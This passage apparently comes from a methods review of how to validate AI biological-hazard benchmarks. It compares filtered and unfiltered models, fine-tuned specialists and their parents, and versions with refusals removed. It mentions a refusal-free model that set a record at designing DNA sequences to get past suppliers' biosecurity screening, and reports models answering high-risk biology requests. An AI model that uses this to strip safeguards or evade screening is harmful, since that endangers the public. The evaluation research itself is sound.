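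### Small models and one benchmark

O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is only slightly larger, scores 72.4% on the full test and 64.6% on the robust questions. The unfiltered model had learned little specialist knowledge that filtering could have prevented. The difference between filtered and unfiltered models might be larger if the unfiltered model learned more from its data.

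The filters missed some relevant documents, and even a small miss rate could leave many of them in a collection of more than 400 million documents. The filters also removed harmless biology texts, so part of the gap may reflect weaker general knowledge of biology. A filtered model therefore has little latent hazard knowledge, but we can't be sure it has none.

All the hazard results come from WMDP-Bio or from questions written from the same collection of papers, which also supplied the filter's word list and the training text. This close match makes the experiment clear, but a filter for a wider or vaguer subject might miss more of the relevant text. The models also had no assistant training, so the experiment can't measure how refusals would affect the result.

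Later language-model studies mostly agree on the direction of the effect. As Maiwald and colleagues summarise them, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering lowered performance on the removed subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters, and *Modular pretraining enables access control* (Roland and colleagues, 2026) reported the same trend between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. Both studies used models smaller than the Deep Ignorance models. The trend suggests that filtering would open a wider gap in a large commercial model, but this is an extrapolation, because such a model is much bigger than those tested.

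### DNA models trained without viruses

Developers also filter the training data for models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose. These models predict the next letter of a sequence, or a missing one. They don't refuse, and the basic test of their predictions isn't multiple choice. A gain on that test must therefore come from new information or from patterns carried over from other sequences, not from compliance, quiz practice or the wording of an answer.

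The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model, left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next letter. DNA has four letters, so a perplexity of 4 amounts to guessing.

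| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 training genomes | The 12 held-out genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Trained on viruses of bacteria | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| Trained on viruses of humans | 2.16 | 3.55 |

The original model did little better than chance. Training on the human viruses greatly improved its performance on those same genomes but only slightly improved it on the held-out ones, where the difference from the control was not statistically significant. We would expect this pattern if the model had learned, and partly memorised, something new. If training had merely unlocked an understanding of human viruses that the model already had, performance on the held-out genomes should have improved much more.

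The same model became slightly better at predicting which mutations help an unseen virus evade antibodies. It scored 0.59 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. So a little of what it learned carried over, but twelve held-out genomes and one prediction task are too little evidence to tell how much.

Training carries over better to test sequences that more closely resemble the training ones. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) held out one species from each of two groups of closely related viruses and trained Evo 2 on the rest. The model soon predicted the missing species as well as a sample of its original training data. They then held out a whole genus, the next level of classification up. Perplexity on the missing genus fell by about 20% in one virus family but did not fall significantly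 in the other, even after much longer training.

The model's quick gain on the missing species is more simply explained by shared DNA than by latent knowledge. Closely related species have much of their DNA in common, so the training set already contained most of what the model needed for the test, even though it had never trained on those sequences. When a genus was held out, which was a stricter test, the improvement mostly disappeared. A language model can likewise appear to have latent knowledge of a held-out fact when it can infer that fact from the training text.

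However, filtering left some useful patterns in Evo 2. Wei and colleagues used laboratory measurements of some viral mutations to fit a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity, then used the fitted model to predict the effects of other mutations. The predictions were about as good as those made in the same way from a model trained on unfiltered data. Viral proteins follow many of the same physical rules as other proteins, so Evo 2 could have learned something relevant from the rest of its training data. But the measurements also supplied new information, so the predictions don't show that all the knowledge was already in Evo 2.

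Evo 2's ordinary predictions, by contrast, showed almost none of this ability. The average rank correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations was 0.034 (1 would be a perfect match), and further training on viral genomes raised it to 0.164. Wei and colleagues compared this with a protein model trained on unfiltered data, but without an unfiltered version of Evo 2, they couldn't measure how much filtering had weakened its predictions.

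### Protein models with unfiltered twins

Maiwald and colleagues pretrained matched pairs of protein models, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. At the largest size, filtering out viral proteins lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in those proteins by 0.124 and left predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. Increasing model size did not make up for most of the missing data. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with unfiltered data but only 0.071 with filtered data. For other proteins, the gains were almost identical, at 0.232 and 0.231.

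One family of viruses accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's decline in predicting missing letters, and the unfiltered model had predicted that family best. The guessable questions in WMDP-Bio follow the same pattern, with the largest gap between the filtered and unfiltered models where the unfiltered model did best. In both cases, the size of the gap is a poor measure of how dangerous the missing knowledge is.

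Further training on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance at every size. Larger models needed more of it because filtering had put them further behind, but the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest. The recovery was fuller than O'Brien and colleagues reported for their language models, though the tests are very different and the removed sequences were exactly the kind of data the protein models needed for their tests. Still, the result shows that a model can finish pretraining with little ability in a subject and acquire it afterward.

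Training without viral data also raised scores on viral proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model to predict laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09. Most of the filtered model's gain was therefore skill at the task, which the unfiltered model gained too. Comparing the filtered model only with the unfiltered model's original score would have made this gain look like recovered knowledge of viruses.

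## Released models before and after domain training

The researchers who built the filtered models also built unfiltered twins, so they knew exactly how the training data differed. Most specialist models have a less clear history because their developers usually start from a general model someone else released. If the extra training reliably added knowledge, anyone checking a hazard benchmark could download specialist models to use as a group known to have more knowledge. Medicine is a good field for testing this because developers have released many medical models whose parent models are also public.

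### Medical models and their parents

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they came from. Meditron, for example, is Llama 2 trained further on clinical guidelines and papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The two models in each pair have the same design and size, so a difference in their scores should come from the medical training.

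The models answered 13 sets of questions from medical exams, research abstracts and nine MMLU subjects, including virology. A small change in a prompt can shift a model's score, and the best prompt often differs between models, so the researchers chose one for each model. They used practice questions to compare up to 110 combinations of question layout and worked examples, and kept the best. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to estimate how large a difference in scores could arise by chance.

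*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten medical language models and added questions about real patients' notes. The table gives the share of comparisons with each outcome when the prompt included three worked examples.

| Questions | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
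|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (2024 paper) | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Patients' notes (2025 paper) | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

Across 91 comparisons (seven model pairs on 13 question sets), the medical models won about 11 and lost about 35. Chance alone would have produced about two wins and two losses, so the training did change the models, but more often for the worse. Only BioMistral consistently beat its parent, and both models in that pair scored fairly poorly.

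Trouble with the answer format doesn't seem to explain the losses. The researchers marked ambiguous written answers as wrong, which could penalise a model that had become worse at following instructions, but the results were similar when they allowed only the option letters as answers. A few medical models had a small handicap because the researchers kept the question layout that the models' developers recommended, which left only 10 combinations to choose from.

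These results conflict with what many of the developers had reported. Jeong and colleagues found that the medical models look better when a tester uses one fixed prompt for every model and doesn't check whether the differences could be due to chance. In their 2025 paper, they reviewed the developers' tests of nine medical models, including two that also read images. Six had compared their model with its parent, but none had tested whether the difference was statistically significant. Testers can make the same mistake with a hazard benchmark. If a developer picks a prompt that suits its biology model and uses it for the parent too, part of the gap between their scores will come from the prompt.

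The medical models did slightly better on medical knowledge, by an average of 1.6%, when Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on a test's own training questions. This fine-tuning removes most differences in skill with the test's format, so the 1.6% may be the best estimate of how much useful medical knowledge the earlier training had added. A lead of 1.6 percentage points on WMDP-Bio would be about 20 questions. On patients' notes, the medical models had no significant lead even after this fine-tuning.

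The researchers suggest that the general models already knew a lot of medicine and may have trained on the same articles. Experiments on teaching models new facts suggest two other explanations. Repeating papers in their original wording is an inefficient way to teach a model their contents, and learning unfamiliar facts can damage what the model already knows. The comparisons can't separate these explanations because the developers of the general models don't fully disclose their pretraining data.

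Some of the medical models had also trained on the tests. Clinical-Camel's training data included 4,000 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. Three Med42 models had trained on all the medical-knowledge question sets, so the 2025 paper left them out of that part of the comparison. A medical model can therefore outscore its parent on a medical test without having learned any medicine beyond the test questions.

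### The four versions of gpt-oss

Most of these medical models come from parent models released in 2023 or early 2024. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, published in August 2025, used a stronger model and the company's own training methods. It also provides better evidence about causes, because Wallace and colleagues tested the larger gpt-oss model after removing its refusals, again after training it to use a web browser, and again after adding biology data to the training.

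They report four main biology tests. In Gryphon Free Response, the tested model writes long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and a language model grades them against detailed rubrics. The Tacit Knowledge test is multiple choice and covers practical know-how that is little known outside the field. In ProtocolQA, the tested model is given a published laboratory procedure containing an error, along with the failed result, and writes a short fix. TroubleshootingBench has the same format but uses procedures that scientists have used themselves and that are not available online.

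The table gives the scores in percent. Each version of gpt-oss includes the changes to its left. The version of o3, an older OpenAI model, also had no refusals and could browse the web.

| Test | Released gpt-oss | No refusals | + browsing | + biology training | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 63 and 80 |
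| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 42 and 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The expert scores, some of which come from OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, are calculated in different ways. On Tacit Knowledge, 63% is the 80th percentile, which only the top fifth of experts beat, and 80% is the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42% and the 80th percentile was 54%. The TroubleshootingBench figure is also an 80th percentile, from only 12 experts.

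Experts scored only about 20% on Gryphon Free Response. Long, thorough answers may score better under the detailed rubrics, and models can produce them more easily than people can. Whatever its cause, the low score would make experts a poor high-ability reference group for checking whether the test ranks people and models correctly.

### What each change added

The released model scored 0 on Gryphon Free Response because it refused the questions. Removing refusals raised the score to 62.5%, which was 87% of the total gain of 71.5 points. Biology training added 4.6 points, but someone who compared just the first and last versions might credit it with the whole gain.

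The released model seldom refused on the other three tests, and removing refusals changed its scores on them by between −4.0 and +0.7 points. The 4.0-point drop on ProtocolQA is about four of its 108 questions, which could easily be chance.

Browsing gave the largest gain on Tacit Knowledge, 8.4 points, or about five more right answers on a 60-question test. A person might answer some of the questions by tracking down a paper's authors, and a browser could plausibly help with those. Browsing added only 0.9 points on TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures aren't online. Looking up an answer is different from both eliciting stored knowledge and learning it in training, so the gain is weak evidence of what the model's parameters contain. It still matters for judging risk, because an attacker can use the web too.

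Biology training added 4.6 points on Gryphon Free Response, 2.6 on ProtocolQA, 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench and 0.3 on Tacit Knowledge. The gain is about three questions on ProtocolQA and about half a question on TroubleshootingBench, where the models and experts answered 52 questions. All four scores rose, which would be a little surprising if the training had done nothing, but the effect was small. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology model's improvement to the removal of refusals and to browsing.

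Cybersecurity is a useful comparison because the released gpt-oss had no refusals for training to remove on those tests and little to gain from browsing, and training on the subject made almost no difference. The model was trained on 264 hacking challenges and tested on harder ones. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but not by more than chance could explain. Training it to imitate successful solutions from another OpenAI model didn't help much either.

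A model may still be able to learn hazardous biology after pretraining. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning and did not use a large collection of reworded papers, as other researchers have done to teach models many new facts. The model had also undergone extensive reinforcement learning before its release, so there may have been little left to elicit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the documents they had filtered out, might produce larger gains.

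### The shortfall on debugging protocols

The biology-trained model still did badly at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, below the median expert's 42%, and 25.7% on TroubleshootingBench, compared with the experts' 36.4%. OpenAI had seen this weakness in early experiments and tried to correct it by having o3 insert errors into procedures from the internet and training gpt-oss to find them.

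Refusals can't explain the shortfall, because the helpful-only version did no better. Giving the model web access didn't close it. On the Tacit Knowledge test, which also includes some troubleshooting, the researchers had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer. The score did not improve, so at least on that test, the model's remaining mistakes were mostly ones it made consistently.

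Later general models have narrowed the gap. OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports that Sol, the strongest version, scored 43.5% on ProtocolQA, slightly above the median expert but still below the 80th percentile. On TroubleshootingBench, Sol scored 48.0%, well above the experts' 36.4%. Biology training had raised gpt-oss's ProtocolQA score by 2.6 points, while Sol scored 15.3 points higher than the biology-trained gpt-oss. A specialist model may therefore have no lead over a general model from another family. In 2025, Kimi K2, an open-weight model that OpenAI had not trained further, already scored about as well as the biology-trained gpt-oss on Tacit Knowledge.

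### Using the biology-trained model as a known-high group

OpenAI deliberately made the biology-trained gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology, but its training data makes it an unreliable known-high model for several benchmarks. The data included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, the biology questions from GPQA, BioLP-bench (a test of laboratory procedures) and part of LAB-Bench, the collection that ProtocolQA comes from. If the model scored highly on WMDP-Bio, it might have memorised the answers, so the score wouldn't show that the benchmark measures hazard knowledge.

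OpenAI's four main tests avoid this problem but overlap with the training data in other ways. OpenAI developed two of them, Gryphon Free response and Tacit Knowledge, with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, as well as a training set about tacit knowledge. That training set may have taught the model what kind of answer Gryphon's experts tend to look for. The training exercises in spotting errors closely resemble ProtocolQA, so practice at the task could explain part of the small gain on that test.

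OpenAI also changed several things at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. The intermediate versions help, but the gain measured for each change depends on the order in which OpenAI made them. No version had biology training without a browser. A model that can look up a fact gains less from having learned it, so browsing could have hidden some of what the model learned from the biology training.

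Suppose a model without a browser knows the answers to 50 questions on a 100-question test, and biology training raises its score by 10 points by teaching it 10 more. If the model could already find 8 of those 10 answers with a browser, the same training would raise its score with the browser by only 2 points. To measure how much knowledge the training added, researchers would need to turn off the final model's browser and compare the model with a copy trained the same way but without the biology data.

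OpenAI did not release the retrained models, so nobody outside the company can run this test on them. But the parameters of the original gpt-oss are public, and other researchers could make their own helpful-only version. That version would avoid the contamination that came with the biology data, though WMDP questions might still have been in the model's original training data. But on a test of knowledge that doesn't provoke refusals, it should score the same as the original.

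### The comparison with o4-mini

OpenAI had already filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. It had not made the same cuts for its model o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues removed o4-mini's refusals in the same way as gpt-oss's and compared the two models. They scored about the same on both general benchmarks and biology.

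Wallace and colleagues conclude that halving the biology data had no substantial effect, and that attackers may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. This is weaker evidence than the comparisons between filtered models and their unfiltered twins, since o4-mini and gpt-oss differ in much more than their biology data. Halving a dataset is also very different from removing a subject. If a fact appears in 200 documents, a model trained on 100 of them will probably still learn it. Halving the data might remove a fact that appears in only two documents, but a benchmark may contain few questions about facts that rare.

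The two models differed in how many obscure facts they knew. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, which tests recall of such facts without web access, o4-mini answered 23.4% of questions correctly and gpt-oss 16.8%. If the biology tests depended heavily on rare facts, o4-mini should probably have scored higher on them too. The equal biology scores could therefore mean that the missing data made little difference to the model, or that the tests don't detect the kind of knowledge it lost. A hazard benchmark that doesn't detect such losses might also fail to detect when later training restores the knowledge.

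### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to review its method before releasing gpt-oss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had already passed the expert baselines on the three other biology tests OpenAI used at the time. A decision on whether a model had reached OpenAI's "High" level of biological risk could therefore depend on that one test.

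METR's recommendations affected the results. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, whose earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. When METR asked for training data that resembled ProtocolQA, OpenAI added the exercises with errors inserted by o3. METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability, and OpenAI responded in part by providing scores for the version with only its refusals removed.

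OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table lists eight, apparently because METR considers its request for clear criteria for the "High" category only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. In the GPT-5.6 card a year later, OpenAI gives an indicative threshold for each of four tests. It put the model in the "High" category as a precaution after the model passed three of them.

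METR's review is good evidence that the elicitation method was reasonable, but it doesn't independently confirm the scores. METR worked at first from a draft and from records of tests on o4-mini, and OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve its report. METR removed a reference to the unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

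SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested the retrained model itself. On SecureBio's four benchmarks, the model performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 (another open-weight model) with browsing.

### Refusals in newer models

Developers now use helpful-only versions mainly so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. When they report results only for the ordinary version, they have to decide how to score refusals. On Tacit Knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored well below the experts' 80% when OpenAI marked refusals and partial, cautious answers as wrong (65%), but above it when OpenAI marked them all as right (83.8%).

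Marking every refusal as right assumes that the model would have answered all of those questions correctly. The two scores imply that it refused about 18.8% of the questions and answered about 80% of the rest correctly. If it were equally accurate on the refused questions, its true score would also be about 80%, almost exactly the expert baseline. Testing a helpful-only version would measure that score directly. On the same test, removing refusals had made no real difference to gpt-oss's score, so the size of the effect depends on a model's safety training as well as on the questions.

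SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers both the version of Sol intended for release and a helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree". For these tests, OpenAI turned off the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so the two versions differed mainly in the refusals Sol learned in training.

Removing those refusals seems to have made almost no difference on tests of knowledge. According to SecureBio, the version intended for release scored about 54% on its virology test, 60% on molecular biology and 68% on a test of niche expertise called World-Class Bio. OpenAI reports the best scores from either version as 53.5%, 60.0% and 68.3%, so the railfree version can't have scored noticeably higher.

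The two versions differed much more on a task that asked them to design genetic sequences that get past the safety screening used by DNA suppliers. The version intended for release refused outright, while the railfree one set a new record. On a less alarming task, rebuilding published biology software from scientific papers, their average scores were close, at 82% and 85%. The gap between the two versions can therefore depend heavily on whether a test provokes refusals.

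The ordinary version is not a clean low-scoring comparison group either. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested the model with its safeguards and found that it refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests.

### A biology model beside its parent

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) allows a comparison between a specialist model and its parent. It reports scores for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power when answering. Its biorisk knowledge test is the Tacit Knowledge test under another name.

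| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1% | 49.6% | 53.3% |
| Biorisk knowledge | 78.3% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 37.3% | 36.7% | 36.4% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7% | 55.3% | 51.2% |

The gain of 9.2 points on TroubleshootingBench is much larger than the 1.1 points that biology training added to gpt-oss. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also scored 7.4 points higher than GPT-5.5 on Labwork Bench, another test based on unpublished laboratory procedures. Neither model should have seen the questions in training, so the two results are fairly good evidence that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 became better at this kind of work. But its ProtocolQA score did not rise, which would be odd if it had become better at troubleshooting in general.

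The lower virology score fits OpenAI's statement that the training did not specifically cover virology or the creation of biological threats. A sound virology test should therefore show little or no gain from that training. Known-groups validation can use this kind of "no difference" prediction, although OpenAI published its explanation with the scores rather than before them.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 could have made even its large gain without learning new facts. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, about 60% of GPT-Rosalind-5.5's gain, and it slightly outscored GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on biorisk knowledge. If GPT-5.5 Pro differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in using more computing power to answer, then GPT-5.5 already had much of the ability needed to score higher. The biology training may have taught GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to use that ability without the extra computing power.

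GPT-Rosalind-5.5 differs from its parent model in what it refuses as well as in its biology training, which also complicates the comparison. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and instead limits access to approved organisations. It still refuses requests for help with biological weapons.

Results in the GPT-5.6 card suggest that the scoring of refusals could matter. The card reports a best score of 84.1% for the GPT-5.6 models on the Tacit Knowledge test, with refusals marked as right, and says GPT-5.5 scored higher. GPT-5.5's score was therefore at least 5.8 points above the 78.3% in the Rosalind card. If the 78.3% counts refusals as wrong, refusals could account for the specialist's entire 2.8-point lead on biorisk knowledge.

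GPT-5.5's score on TroubleshootingBench also differs between the two documents. It is 44.1% in the Rosalind card but above 48.0% in the other document, where OpenAI describes Sol's 48.0% as lower than GPT-5.5's score. Different test settings may explain this. If the higher figure is the fairer baseline, the specialist's lead shrinks from 9.2 points to less than 5.3.

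## What a score gap can show about a hazard benchmark

GPT-Rosalind-5.5's lead over its parent on some biology tests could have several causes, and each would lead to a different conclusion about the tests. Cronbach and Meehl held that researchers validate a particular kind of inference from a test's scores, never the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same principle to AI, arguing that anyone who draws a conclusion from a benchmark score needs to state and check the conditions under which it holds. When a modified model outscores its original, the main thing to check is what caused the gap.

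### What each cause implies

If a model scores higher because it has stopped refusing, the benchmark partly measures willingness to answer. That is a flaw only if the benchmark is meant to measure knowledge alone. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes tasks that are designed to measure both hazardous knowledge and the tendency to refuse. Such tasks suit a chatbot that people can use only as released, because its refusals limit what they get from it, but they are misleading for an open-weight model, because its users can train the refusals away.

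A combined score can also hide a large difference in knowledge. On a test with written answers, a model that knows 80% of the answers but refuses half the questions scores the same as one that knows 40% and never refuses.

A gain from format practice shows that benchmark scores depend partly on practice at taking tests. Desai and colleagues found signs that this problem is widespread when they compared how different benchmarks rank the same 53 models. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, benchmarks meant to measure the same subject ranked the models more similarly. But a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly (a coefficient of 0.275, against 0.138 for a shared subject). The results of one multiple-choice refusal test were more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of other refusal tests.

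The right remedy depends on what the model learned from practice. If it learned to match an answer to its letter, its score after practice is more accurate, and testers should give every model the same practice. If it learned to pick the longest option, its score before practice is more accurate, and the test writers need to fix the options. Bean and colleagues recommend testing format skills separately, which would help tell these cases apart.

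If training unlocked latent knowledge, the original model's score understated what it knew. Both models would then store the same facts, so they would score equally on a perfect test of stored knowledge. The modified model should still score higher on a test of what people can get by ordinary questioning, because its users do get more. The benchmark's makers need to choose which of these to measure before they run the comparison, or they could count either result as a success. The low score matters most for decisions about the original model. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent capability can look exactly like an absent one to researchers who see only the model's performance before training.

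A model that gains new knowledge from fine-tuning belongs in the known-high group, provided that the developer chose the training data independently of the benchmark's questions. If the developer picked papers because they answer those questions, a higher score shows only that the model learned the answers, not that the questions cover what an attacker would need to know. Biosecurity experts could avoid this problem by using a threat model to choose the papers, without seeing the benchmark.

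*Development and initial psychometric assessment of the race-related attitudes and multiculturalism scale* recommends known-groups validation when theory or earlier research already shows that the groups differ. A study can appear to meet this condition without actually meeting it. *Translation, validation, and comparison of genetic knowledge scales in Greek and German* reports that several genetics questionnaires clearly separated people with high and low knowledge, but the groups were based on people's own estimates of their knowledge. Calling a model a biology specialist because its developer trained it on biology is a similar kind of label.

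In fine-tuning, researchers create the difference between groups themselves, which is a large advantage over sorting people into groups. Cronbach and Meehl considered such experiments more powerful than retesting people after experiences nobody controlled. They cite Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on conventional verbal tests. He argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planfulness. By the same reasoning, training on pathogen papers should raise a model's score on a hazard benchmark but not on tests of law or history.

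Comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it was tuned from also keeps size constant. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that size predicts benchmark scores so strongly that some statistical estimates of models' capabilities are little more than measures of size. If researchers compare a large model they consider dangerous with a small one they consider safe, the score gap may reflect the difference in size.

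### An invented example

Real experiments have not yet separated all these causes in one model, so this example uses invented figures. A general model scores 45% on a four-option hazard benchmark, and a biology model made from it scores 60%. The developer trains two further copies to find out what caused the 15-point gain. The scoring software uses only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so outright refusals don't affect the scores.

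| Version | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 45% | – |
| With practice on harmless questions | 53% | 8 points |
| With practice, plus technical text lacking the tested facts | 56% | 3 points |
| With practice, plus technical text containing the tested facts | 60% | 4 points |

The two sets of technical text match in length, style and subject. They differ only in whether they contain the facts the benchmark tests.

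More than half of the gap comes from practice with questions. Another 3 points come from text that does not state the answers. This text may have unlocked latent knowledge, taught the model enough background biology to rule out some wrong options, or made it better at recognising plausible wording. Only the last 4 points depend on the tested facts. Someone who saw only the first and last scores could attribute the whole gap to those facts, which is nearly four times their actual contribution.

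On a test as long as WMDP-Bio, a 4-point gap is about 51 more right answers. The model would need to learn roughly 68 facts to gain that many, because it would already have answered about 17 of those 68 questions correctly by random guessing.

Some of these points may still come from facts the general model had partly learned in pretraining and the technical text reinforced, rather than from new knowledge. The developer can check this by counting the gains separately for facts the general model sometimes got right before this training and facts it never got right, much as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did.

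Splitting up the gap also assumes that each kind of training adds the same number of points whatever other training the model has had. This may not hold. Practice with lettered options may increase the gain from new facts, because a model that can't handle the format can't show what it has learned. Practice may also reduce that gain if it teaches the model to exploit clues. For example, learning the facts behind 100 four-option questions adds about 75 right answers if the model had been guessing at random, but only 50 if it was already using clues to get half of them right.

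The developer can test the assumption by training two more copies on the technical texts without any question practice. These results are invented too.

| | No technical text | Text lacking the tested facts | Text containing the tested facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question practice | 45% | 49% | 51% |
| Question practice | 53% | 56% | 60% |

The tested facts add 2 points without practice and 4 points with it. If the effects added up, the facts would add 4 points either way, and the scores without practice would be 45%, 48% and 52%. The developer should report both the 2-point and the 4-point gain, because neither is the true contribution of the facts.

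Differences this small could also be due to chance. To check, the developer would need to train each version several times and compare the copies question by question. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### When there is no gap

Suppose a developer trains a model on pathogen papers and its score doesn't change. Cronbach and Meehl give three reasons a prediction about a test can fail. The test may not measure what it is supposed to, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly.

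If training on papers doesn't raise a model's score on a hazard benchmark, three explanations are plausible. The benchmark may not detect the knowledge the model gained. This kind of training may not make a model more knowledgeable, as the superficial alignment hypothesis implies. Or the run may have failed because it was too short or because the model forgot as many facts as it learned.

A benchmark can also be too easy to show a difference. If both models already answer nearly every question correctly, new knowledge can barely raise the score. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning the best models' scores had bunched together.

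Small studies are especially hard to interpret when they find no clear difference. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, the company's model, or Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant. It nevertheless concludes that neither model gives novices material help, which a small trial can't establish by finding no clear difference between two models.

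If the scores show no gap, the developer needs evidence from outside the benchmark that the training worked before interpreting the result. For example, people who haven't seen the benchmark could write short-answer questions about facts in the training papers, using new wording. The original model should fail most of these questions, and the trained model should answer many of them correctly. The developer could also add a few invented facts to the papers, such as the properties of an enzyme that doesn't exist, and ask about those.

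The developer should set the pass mark before training. Otherwise, anyone disappointed by the result could blame the training and keep the benchmark. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers revise a theory after a failed prediction but require them to test the revision on new data. If a proper study of a published test gives essentially negative results, they think people should stop using the test.

| | Benchmark score rises | Benchmark score doesn't rise |
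|---|---|---|
| The model learned the facts | The benchmark may detect the new knowledge, if other causes are ruled out | The benchmark may be insensitive |
| The model didn't learn the facts | Something else raised the score | The result is uninformative |

Even if the model learned the facts, the developer must work out how large a gap to expect before calling the benchmark insensitive. Suppose the papers answer 5% of the questions on a test as long as WMDP-Bio, or about 64, and the model learns half of those answers. If it had been guessing at random on those questions, it should now get about 24 more right, a gain of 1.9 points. If the two models also differ on about 200 other questions for random reasons, the net effect of those differences would often be 14 questions or more in either direction, which could easily hide most of the gain.

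The developer could score only the questions that the papers answer, where the expected gain is about 37 points. If that score doesn't rise, the benchmark probably fails to detect the new knowledge. If it rises but the overall score doesn't, the benchmark detects the facts it covers but covers too few of the facts in the papers.

### Controls for each cause

One of the most useful controls compares questions that the training text answers with questions it doesn't. If a model gains 12 points on the first kind and 3 on the second, then fewer refusals, format practice and general familiarity with biology can't easily explain the extra 9 points, because they should help with both kinds.

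The gap between scores on trained and held-out facts could come partly from differences between the two sets of questions, for example if one has more obvious clues in its options. The developer can remove this problem by dividing the facts at random into two halves and training one copy of the model on each. Every question then tests a trained fact for one copy and a held-out fact for the other. The developer must first remove any held-out facts that a model could infer from the training text.

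Cloze scoring and written answers both remove the effects of lettered options. Testers who use written answers should compare helpful-only versions of both models, so that refusals don't affect the result.

Neither method shows whether a model knew the facts before training. To test that, the developer can use a filtered model. If it gains as much from the papers as an ordinary model does, latent knowledge probably doesn't explain the gain.

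| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only versions of both models | Fewer refusals | Format practice, clues in the options, latent knowledge and new facts |
| Equal practice on unrelated questions | A difference in format practice | Clues in the options, latent knowledge and new facts |
| Cloze scoring or written answers | Skill with letters and comparison of the options | Latent knowledge and new facts, plus refusals if answers are written |
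| Questions the text answers against questions it doesn't | General effects of training, including better access to other facts | Half-known facts that the text strengthened |
| A filtered model | Most latent knowledge | Format practice, clues in the options and new facts |

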